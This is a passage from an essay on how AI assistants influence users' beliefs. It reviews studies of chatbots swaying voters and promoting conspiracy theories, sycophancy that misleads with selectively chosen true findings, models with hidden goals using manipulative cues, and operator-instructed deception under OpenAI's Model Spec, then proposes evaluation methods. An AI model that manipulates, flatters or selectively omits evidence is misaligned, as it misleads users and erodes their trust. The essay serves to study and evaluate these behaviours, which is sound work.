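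Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues ran similar experiments before three national elections. They assigned each participant a chatbot instructed to argue for one candidate, be respectful and stick to facts. Among 2,306 Americans, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

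Here too, the model became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Most of its claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Telling a chatbot to be factual evidently doesn't guarantee that it will be equally accurate whatever it argues for.

Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. On the hidden-influence account, it therefore matters what has to be hidden. The attempt to persuade wasn't hidden, but a voter talking to the Harris chatbot couldn't see which facts about Harris it had left out. Rand similarly told Patricia Waldron that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

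All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the researchers paid participants. Unpaid users may not spend nine minutes discussing pensions policy with a chatbot.

### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Earlier findings about what facts can do were more encouraging. Many psychologists thought people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as certainty or control, and so would not respond much to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue them out of it, while others talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

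In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale among participants who had discussed their conspiracy theory with a chatbot than among the others. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. The researchers found no significant rebound two months after the first study. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. The participants' beliefs responded more to reasons than the theories about psychological needs implied.

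But the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a model that argued for or against it. The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

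| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief: model argued for the theory | Change in belief: model argued against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

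In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. People also rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory, and said it told them more that was new to them. So approving of the arguments at the time did not protect people here either. However, when participants who had talked to the model promoting the theory then talked to one that corrected its false claims, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

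The study with the truthful model is the most relevant to reply (b). Telling the model to be truthful reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but belief still rose by 4.6 points, even though a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. The remaining false claims might explain some of that rise, but they were few, and I think much of it likely came from true claims that the model selected because they favoured the theory.

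The models arguing *against* conspiracy theories also had a fixed conclusion to argue for, so the objection that they were no better is partly right. A model instructed this way isn't reporting where it thinks the evidence points, and the instruction would have been just as one-sided if one of the theories had been true. The main difference is that the researchers had good grounds for thinking that most of the theories were false. Similarly, a pharmacist who tries hard to talk Maya out of a dangerous combination has a conclusion in mind, but she reached it by reading the research.

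### A perfectly rational user

Two mathematical models from 2026 suggest that selected truths can mislead people who are not reasoning badly. Both concern sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate what they say.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who changes her credences exactly as probability theory requires. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in some claim, and each round of conversation goes like this:

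1. She states an opinion about the claim. The more confident she is of one side, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two new findings. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one finding. Sometimes it picks at random, and sometimes it picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
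4. She updates her credence, assuming that the chatbot picked at random.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false. This happened in about half the conversations when the chatbot could invent findings and every reply was sycophantic. It happened less often when the chatbot could report only true findings, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even if only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

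A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the supplement doesn't work, so each finding has a 40% chance of being favourable. Maya sounds hopeful every time she asks, and the assistant reports a favourable finding whenever at least one of the two findings is favourable. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6<sup>2</sup>, or 64%. Over 25 replies, she can expect to read about 16 favourable findings and 9 unfavourable ones, while an assistant that picked at random would give her about 10 favourable and 15 unfavourable.

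If Maya thinks the assistant picks at random, each favourable finding multiplies her odds that the supplement works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. After 16 favourable findings and 9 unfavourable ones, her odds are 1.5<sup>7</sup>, or about 17 to 1. But if she knows how the assistant chooses, she should treat a favourable report as only weak evidence, because its probability is 84% if the supplement works and 64% if it doesn't. An unfavourable report is strong evidence against the supplement, because the assistant gives one only when both findings are unfavourable.

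| What Maya reads in 25 replies | How she thinks the assistant chose | Her credence that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 favourable, 15 unfavourable | At random (correct) | 12% |
| 16 favourable, 9 unfavourable | At random (wrong) | 94% |
| 16 favourable, 9 unfavourable | Favourable if possible (correct) | 5% |

Every finding in the table is true, and Maya calculates correctly. She is misled in the second row because she makes a false assumption about how the assistant chose what to tell her.

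Chandra and colleagues also tested whether warning users would help, by simulating a user who knows that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. The warning helped a lot but didn't remove the problem. When at least a fifth of the replies were sycophantic, a chatbot that reported only true findings still made the simulated user confident of falsehoods significantly more often than an impartial one did. True but selected findings misled warned users more than invented ones did. The researchers suspect this is because selection is harder to detect.

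Probability theory does limit how badly this user can do. If she starts at even odds and her assumptions about the chatbot are right, her chance of ever becoming 99% confident of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. Real people will usually do worse. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions while talking to chatbots and kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that the chatbot was just agreeing with them.

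Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model, the user says which hypothesis she favours, and the chatbot gives her an example of the kind she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true. She treats the example as a fresh piece of evidence about the world. They prove that, averaged over the hypotheses she might name and the examples she might get, her credence in each hypothesis after the conversation is the same as before:

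E[P(*h* | old evidence and new example)] = P(*h* | old evidence)

So on average she learns nothing, but any one user is likely to become more and more confident. Suppose that 100 users each start with a credence of 0.3 in the true hypothesis, and in every round each names a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to their current credences. After enough rounds, about 30 of them will be almost certain of the truth and about 70 almost certain of something false. They now feel sure, but they are right only about as often as if they had picked a hypothesis at random using their starting credences.

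Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment with 557 people, based on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, and it showed them another sequence. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might show them 8, 10, 12. That sequence fits the real rule too, so it isn't a lie, but it gives them no chance to find out that their guess is too narrow.

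| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The last row is the most worrying, because nobody had told that chatbot (GPT-5.1) to confirm anything. People who used it became more confident, but they found the rule only a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences. Some of this gap might be due to differences in who finished the task, since more people dropped out of the random group. People also care much less about guessing a number rule than about their health or politics, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those topics.

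Neither mathematical model covers everything that happens in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot messages in the logs it examined told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. This is flattery rather than a selection of facts, and it could affect people in ways that a perfectly rational user would ignore. But the models do show that a sycophantic assistant can mislead users without flattering them, even when they reason well.

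### What is wrong with the favourable trials

In reply (b), Maya is in much the same position as the rational user. She has no reason to doubt that the trials in the reply are a fair sample, so she treats them as one.

The view that manipulation bypasses reason therefore can't explain what is wrong with (b). The hidden-influence account explains it better, since the assistant hides that it left out the unfavourable trials. But an assistant leaves things out of every reply, usually without saying so, and we need to know which omissions matter. Noggle's account works if the assistant thinks Maya's new confidence is a mistake, but less well if it has no view about that and has just learned that users like good news.

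Klenk's account comes closest, but it needs a small change. Each favourable trial is a real reason to believe in the supplement, and the assistant made sure Maya saw it, so in that sense it did care whether she saw reasons. But it didn't care whether the reasons she saw fairly represented all the reasons available. The criterion based on Hieronymi's work, "offer considerations that bear on the question", therefore has to apply to the whole selection and not just to each item in it.

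I think the criterion needs two additions. First, the assistant should choose what to say because it helps the user find out whether the claim is true, not because it leads her to a conclusion that she, the assistant or its developer would prefer. Second, the assistant shouldn't leave out anything that would noticeably change a careful reader's conclusion.

An assistant needs both a good aim and a fair selection of evidence. If it wants Maya to know the truth but its search tool returns only pages from the manufacturer, its selection is as misleading as reply (b). James could have given Jacques a perfectly fair summary of the debate about God and still have been using it to get him killed. The worst thing about that case is what James wanted to happen to Jacques. In a less dramatic version, the assistant with an agenda might report the trials fairly only as long as they favour the supplement.

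An assistant's aim, in this sense, doesn't have to be a conscious intention. An assistant trained on users' approval may learn to mention the findings they hope for, even if nobody planned this. Suppose four trials found a benefit and six found none, and reply (b) mentions only the four. If the assistant would have mentioned only the six had the results been reversed, it is choosing trials by their results.

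The assistant can choose trials by their quality without misleading the user. It can leave out a trial on mice, or one with eight participants, if it would have done so whatever the trial found. It can also argue for a conclusion, as the pharmacist does, if it would have argued for the opposite had the evidence supported it.

Maya might also ask for a one-sided selection because she is preparing for a debate and wants the best case for the supplement. Reply (b) would then be what she needs. The sentences are the same, but she now knows how the assistant chose them and can allow for it, as in the last row of the table about her 25 replies. For the same reason, an assistant with room for only a few trials can make up for much of what it leaves out by saying how it chose them. Telling her that "four trials found a benefit, and six others, including the two largest, found none" would help her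 much more than a general warning that AI systems are sometimes biased.

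## Turning the accounts into tests of an assistant

An assistant that tells Maya about the six failed trials as well as the four successful ones is following a policy that its developer could write down and other people could test. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, contains such policies. Its chapter "Seek the truth together" covers how the models may influence what users believe. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document, so the rules describe the behavior the company is aiming for, which may differ from what ChatGPT does.

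OpenAI published this version in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update added principles for teenage users, and an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The rule closest to epistemic agency, "Don't have an agenda", forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI's reason is that "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

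Forming an opinion doesn't require choosing it at will, so involuntarists can accept this reason. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of control over belief its rules protect, but each of them makes most sense if users have a particular kind:

| Rule | What the assistant should do | Control that users would need to have |
|---|---|---|
| Don't have an agenda | Never steer users for purposes of its own | Making up their own minds |
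| Assume an objective point of view | Describe the significant views fairly, in proportion to their support | Choosing between reasonable views |
| Do not lie | Say nothing false, and hold back nothing that would change the picture | Inquiry |
| Don't be sycophantic | Give the same facts however the user phrases the question | Responsiveness to reasons |
| Highlight possible misalignments | Point out when a conversation may conflict with the user's long-term goals | Reflection |

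The match is approximate, since a ban on lying, for instance, makes sense on every account of epistemic agency. But the table shows that OpenAI isn't relying on any single account.

Part of OpenAI's rule about agendas goes too far if taken literally. It wants the assistant to support users' explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions", but an assistant that warns Maya about her heart medicine is attempting to influence her conclusion. OpenAI can't mean to forbid this, because it also tells the assistant to emphasise the best-supported positions on factual questions and to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. For example, it rejects a sample answer that calls "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" a complex question.

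OpenAI is more wary of persuasion than of plain statements. In one example, a user keeps insisting that the Earth is flat, and the assistant is supposed to reply that scientists disagree, then add "but I'm not here to persuade you!" That seems right for the shape of the Earth. Maya's pharmacist would try harder than that to stop her taking a dangerous combination, and nobody would call that disrespectful. OpenAI's rule about long-term goals gives the assistant some room to do the same, because the assistant has to respect the user's decision only once she understands the concern. If Maya's answer shows that she has misunderstood the warning, the assistant can explain it again.

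Under the rule about long-term goals, the assistant assumes by default that users want to learn, improve themselves and find the truth. Most people would probably endorse those goals on reflection, but the assistant is guessing that Maya would, without asking her. The guess is fairly safe when it leads the assistant to correct a factual error. It is riskier in another of OpenAI's examples, in which someone who wants to resign tomorrow asks for help with the letter, and the assistant first reminds them that they are saving for a house.

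When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the document, it summarized the chapter on truth-seeking as empowering users "to make their own best decisions". Decisions are easier to leave to people than beliefs. Maya can still decide whether to buy the supplement after any of the five replies, including the one that frightened her.

### Whose agenda?

The rule about agendas covers only the assistant's own agenda. Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, and those companies can give the model instructions that users don't see. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them, and nobody can override a "root" rule. The rules against lying and sycophancy are only defaults, so a company can explicitly switch them off in its app.

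In one example, a company builds a chatbot called Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tells it to hide this from users. When a user asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. In another, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is "No", with an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It adds that some intentional deception breaks its usage policies and can lead to action against the company's account, so it relies on enforcing those policies as well as on the model's behaviour.

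Suppose the maker of a sleep app has a deal with the supplement's manufacturer and tells the model to mention only favourable trials. The agenda belongs to the app's maker, not the assistant. A root rule forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models, but a supplement manufacturer is neither. OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or undermining human autonomy, and allowing this instruction would arguably break that promise. But the examples about Fred and affirmative action suggest that the model might follow the instruction.

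Users of ChatGPT have more protection. OpenAI says that where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT, the assistant must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. How well the rules protect Maya therefore depends on which product she uses, although a one-sided reply would mislead her equally in either.

It is reasonable to let companies make an assistant take sides when users expect it. Most customers expect a shop's chatbot to recommend the shop's own products and can allow for this, much as Maya can when she asks for one side of a debate. Users can't allow for it when they don't know the assistant is taking sides, so an evaluator has to test the finished app, with the company's instructions in place, as well as the underlying model.

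OpenAI treats politics more strictly. A root rule forbids the assistant to help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. It should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it may write a persuasive speech for a general audience. The rule applies even when users ask the assistant to change their own views. In OpenAI's example, a 41-year-old father of two who is thinking of voting for one candidate asks for the case against. The assistant can give him general arguments but not ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored arguments by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

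OpenAI's rule permits a fact-filled speech for everyone but forbids a letter tailored to one neighbour. If the aim is to limit how much AI can change people's political views, the rule may target the wrong thing. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion much more than tailoring the conversation to the listener did. But the tailored letter would be wrong even if it didn't work, because its author is looking for a weakness in the neighbour instead of a reason to give him.

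### Counting manipulative cues

In a study that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms of manipulation. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for that person. The researchers measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in a model's messages, and outcome harm by checking whether people changed their beliefs or acted differently.

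The researchers ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health. The health experiments were quite close to Maya's situation. Participants who chose sleep read about two invented supplements, one that worked quickly but could leave people groggy in the morning and another that was slower but gentler. They rated their preference from 0 to 100, learned more about the supplements and rated them again. They could then give up part or all of their bonus for a low-cost supplement trial, from three days' supply for 20% of the bonus to seven days' for all of it. In the policy experiments, participants could sign petitions and donate to a campaign, and in the investment experiments they could stake part of a bonus on an investment.

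The researchers assigned people at random to three groups of about equal size:

- **Told to use cues:** participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting one of the supplements, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Hidden goal only:** the model had the same sort of goal but no instruction to use cues. The researchers told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.
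- **Cards:** participants read information on cards and didn't talk to an AI.

Another language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to use cues, and in 8.8% of responses from the model with only a hidden goal. A model can therefore use these tactics without being told to, but the 8.8% figure doesn't measure how often people meet them in ordinary use, where the model would usually have no hidden goal.

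The table shows which groups differed on the four outcomes. "No clear difference" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the three groups.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Both AI groups above cards | "Told to use cues" highest, cards lowest | "Hidden goal only" below cards |
| View switched sides | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | "Told to use cues" above both others |
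| Agreed to a further step, such as signing a petition | Both AI groups above cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both AI groups above cards | No clear difference |

In public policy, cues were more than three times as common in one AI group as in the other, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any outcome. The instruction to use cues seemed to affect some outcomes in investment and health, but nobody counted the cues in those conversations. So the number of cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs changed, though this doesn't show that manipulative tactics never work.

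The results for particular cues were mixed too. People were *less* likely to move towards the model's view in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, so appeals to fear may make people less receptive, or the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting.

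### What a cue count can't show

If cue counts had predicted belief change, developers could have used them as a warning before releasing a model. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped for this, because a model's messages are much easier to examine in advance than its effects on people. Their results suggest that a low count doesn't show that users' beliefs are safe. A high count is still a problem, because trying to frighten Maya out of thinking clearly is disrespectful even if she ignores it.

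A count also depends on which cues are listed. None of the eight involves leaving out evidence or flattering the user. Of Maya's five replies, only (c), the frightening one, would clearly raise the count. Reply (b) could omit every unfavourable trial and reply (d) could tell her what she hoped to hear, and both might score zero. A careless judge might also mistake an accurate warning about her heart medicine for an appeal to fear.

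Selection is easy to overlook in this study because the cards were one-sided, as were the AI's arguments. In the health experiments, each person who read cards saw three good reviews of one supplement and three bad reviews of the other, which is much like reply (b). The study can therefore show whether a chatbot moves people more than one-sided cards do, but not how much one-sidedness itself moves them, because nobody received a fair selection. The cards were unusually persuasive in health, which may partly explain why the chatbots did so badly there by comparison. The researchers suspect that participants found focus-group reviews more appealing than the search results and analysts' views on the other cards.

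The health experiments also couldn't show whether people ended up closer to the truth, because the supplements didn't exist and neither was the better choice. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind in the model's direction, whether a trick or a good argument caused it, and that difference matters most in a test of respect.

A result from one setting may not apply in another. Compared with cards, the chatbots were most effective in investment and least effective in health. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer who tested an assistant only on British voters would learn little about how it affects patients in India.

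### The harm threshold in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires more than process harm before it prohibits a practice. As Akbulut and colleagues quote it, Article 5 prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when they "cause or are likely to cause... significant harm". Regulators can therefore act before anyone has been hurt, but only if significant harm is likely.

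Suppose reply (c) frightens Maya into buying a useless supplement, and she loses a little money. If the same reply persuades her to take the supplement with her heart medicine, she could end up in hospital. The second case is far more likely to reach the law's threshold, assuming the law covers the technique, but the assistant disregards her judgment equally in both cases. An assistant can therefore comply with Article 5 without respecting a user's epistemic agency.

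That isn't necessarily a fault in the law. Penalties are imprecise, and few people would want regulators to investigate every frightening sentence a chatbot writes. But a harm threshold makes it easier to overlook damage that is small for each person. If ten million people each spent £20 on a useless supplement, they would lose £200 million in total, and few would think it worth complaining. The DeepMind researchers cite this kind of accumulation as one reason to study minor harms.

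Another reason is that researchers can't ethically set out to cause participants significant harm, so they have to work with small stakes, such as a bonus of a few dollars. Anyone judging whether an assistant is likely to cause significant harm has to extrapolate from these small-stakes experiments.

### Tests without human users

Testing assistants on simulated users, as HumanAgencyBench does, is cheaper than using real users, and the tests are easy to repeat. The benchmark tests whether an assistant corrects a false claim, which can reveal a failure that counting manipulative cues would miss, because an assistant can let an error stand without using any such cue.

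But no real person's belief changes in the test, so it can't show whether Maya would accept the correction or whether she would do so for a good reason. An assistant that corrected her by making her feel stupid would still count as having corrected her.

Akbulut and colleagues mention another benchmark, DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design patterns, including sycophancy and tactics for keeping users talking. It could catch reply (d), which the eight cues in their own study would miss. But it examines single replies, so it can't detect influence that builds up over months, such as an assistant gradually teaching Maya to trust her feelings about health claims.

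An assistant may also behave differently with simulated users. In the DeepMind researchers' artificial conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative cues more often than it did with real people, whether or not it was instructed to use them. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. A benchmark with simulated users can still help compare models, but its figures may not match what real users experience.

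### Five criteria and five replies

The philosophical accounts suggest five criteria, which don't always agree about the replies to Maya. The table assumes that four trials found a benefit and six didn't, that reply (a) names the trials, and that the verdict in reply (e) is accurate and comes from an assistant that is usually right.

| Criterion | (a) Mixed evidence | (b) Favourable trials only | (c) Fear | (d) Agreement with her hopes | (e) Verdict without reasons |
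|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice:** leave open every reasonable view | Passes | Fails | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the wording |
| **Relevant reasons:** offer what bears on the question, and let her settle it | Passes | Passes, unless the selection has to be fair | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| **Open inquiry:** let her check sources and see alternatives | Passes | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Fails mildly |
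| **Informed endorsement:** she would still think her belief well founded if she knew how the reply influenced her | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| **Responsiveness:** her belief would have been different if the evidence had been | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Reply (b) passes the test of relevant reasons only if the evaluator judges its sentences one at a time and ignores how the assistant selected them.

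Reply (c) is hard to judge by the criteria of choice and open inquiry because both concern what is available to Maya. The assistant could frighten her and still link to all ten trials. Every reasonable view and the evidence would then be open to her in principle, but she might be too anxious to use them well. The other three criteria concern how the reply affects her, so the problem is easier to identify with them.

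Reply (d) passes if "leaving the choice to the user" means going along with the view she prefers, but fails if it means keeping her aware of the other reasonable view, because the assistant tells her that the supplement works without mentioning that she could reasonably stay undecided. The second reading is better, but a developer could easily choose the first by mistake, since deferring to users can feel like respecting them.

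The disagreement about reply (e) is more substantial. An accurate verdict keeps Maya's belief in line with the evidence, but she has no way to notice if the assistant starts getting things wrong. Someone who cares mainly about true beliefs will worry less about this than someone who cares about her ability to keep inquiring. Naming the main trials would often satisfy both.

Adding up the passes to give each reply a score out of five would be a mistake. Reply (c) might get two if an evaluator resolved both unclear cases in its favour, but those passes would not make up for frightening her.

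### What an evaluator would need

To test whether an assistant leaves reasonable views open, an evaluator needs some questions that informed people answer differently on the same evidence and others that the evidence settles. Without the second set, an assistant could pass by telling everyone that opinions differ. The two sets also need separate scores, because an average could hide this problem. If 80 out of 100 questions are open, an assistant that hedges on every question scores 80%, even if it tells people with heart conditions that experts disagree about a dangerous drug combination. OpenAI approves of hedging on one settled question, whether the tooth fairy is real. Its approved reply begins by saying that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, because a child may be listening. This is kind to children, but it would be a bad way to answer a question about medicines.

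To test the criterion of relevant reasons, the evaluator has to find out what changed the user's belief. The evaluator could split a reply into the sentences about the trials and everything else, then randomly assign people to read one part, the other or the whole reply. If the sentences about the trials alone raise people's belief by 3 points on average, and the whole reply raises it by 12, most of the effect depends on something other than the evidence, perhaps on the way a frightening introduction made people read it. The evaluator could also ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the considerations it gave Maya are relevant to whether the supplement works. If it calls star signs irrelevant there but uses them to persuade her, it fails by its own standard. An assistant could pass both tests with reply (b), since the effect would come from real trials and the model would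 rightly call them relevant.

To catch (b), the evaluator needs a list of the trials from a source other than the assistant, to compare with what Maya saw. If an assistant picked four of the ten trials at random, the chance of getting exactly the four favourable ones would be (4/10) × (3/9) × (2/8) × (1/7), or 1 in 210. One such reply is therefore good evidence that the assistant wasn't picking at random. It doesn't prove bias, because the four favourable trials might also be the four best. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to check the trials' quality, or see whether the assistant still picks the same trials when their results are reversed.

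The same list helps to test whether an inquiry is open, but the evaluator also needs to know whether users can check the sources. The links should work, the pages should support what the assistant says about them, and an ordinary reader should be able to find the relevant passage. An assistant could pass a simple check for sources by adding forty links that nobody will open, or by citing all ten trials while telling users in a heading that they don't need to read them. Counting clicks on links wouldn't solve this, because it would reward assistants whose answers are so vague that users have to look elsewhere, and penalise those that people have good reason to trust. It would be more useful to give a reply containing a deliberate mistake to users who have agreed to take part in such a study, and see how many can find it.

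Testing for informed endorsement requires measuring the user's belief at least three times: before the reply, after it, and after a true account of how the reply influenced her. The DeepMind experiments came close to this. After participants gave their final view, Akbulut and colleagues explained the experiment to them in a video and a text, then gave them a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. The researchers could have asked for their views again after the quiz. This wouldn't have worked for the supplements, because participants would have learned that the supplements didn't exist, but it could have worked for the policies, such as reforming farm subsidies in India.

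The evaluator would also need a comparison group who received a fair reply and an equally detailed account of how it influenced them. Such an account can reduce confidence in even a sound belief, so the evaluator would measure how much more confidence people lose when the reply was manipulative.

The evaluator should write the account, because an assistant that wrote its own could pass this test dishonestly by telling Maya that it had only reported the evidence. Ratings can't replace the account either. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that had the potential to distort their beliefs.

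To write a true account, though, the evaluator has to know why the assistant replied as it did, and asking it may not be enough. It is more reliable to change one thing at a time and see whether the reply changes. This is also the way to test responsiveness. The evaluator can ask about the supplement in four versions, with trials that are mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable, and with a Maya who sounds hopeful or doubtful. Suppose an assistant says that the supplement works with these (invented) frequencies:

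| | Maya sounds hopeful | Maya sounds doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Trials mostly favourable | 95% | 30% |
| Trials mostly unfavourable | 90% | 10% |

Changing the trials makes a difference of 5 percentage points when she is hopeful and 20 when she is doubtful, an average of 12.5. Changing her mood makes a difference of 65 or 80 points, an average of 72.5. This assistant mostly reports Maya's hopes back to her. It breaks OpenAI's sycophancy rule that the facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

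The evaluator should measure people's beliefs as well as the assistant's replies. An assistant might always give the right verdict, but so timidly that nobody believes it. Or it might get people to believe the right things by repeating them until they felt familiar. Users' beliefs would then track the evidence, as they would with a reliable brain implant, but not through any process of their own. To detect this, the evaluator could ask people why they hold the belief and whether they remember the assistant telling them, though people sometimes invent such explanations.

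A model might also behave well only because it recognises that the trials are invented, or it might be honest about supplements in general but biased about a single brand. Real trials make the test harder to recognise, but an evaluator can't reverse their results and can only look for pairs of similar products with different records. The best protection against a narrow bias is to find out who pays the company behind the app and ask the model about their products. Even a thorough test covers only the version tested, so someone has to repeat it when the developer updates the model or the app's maker changes its hidden instructions.
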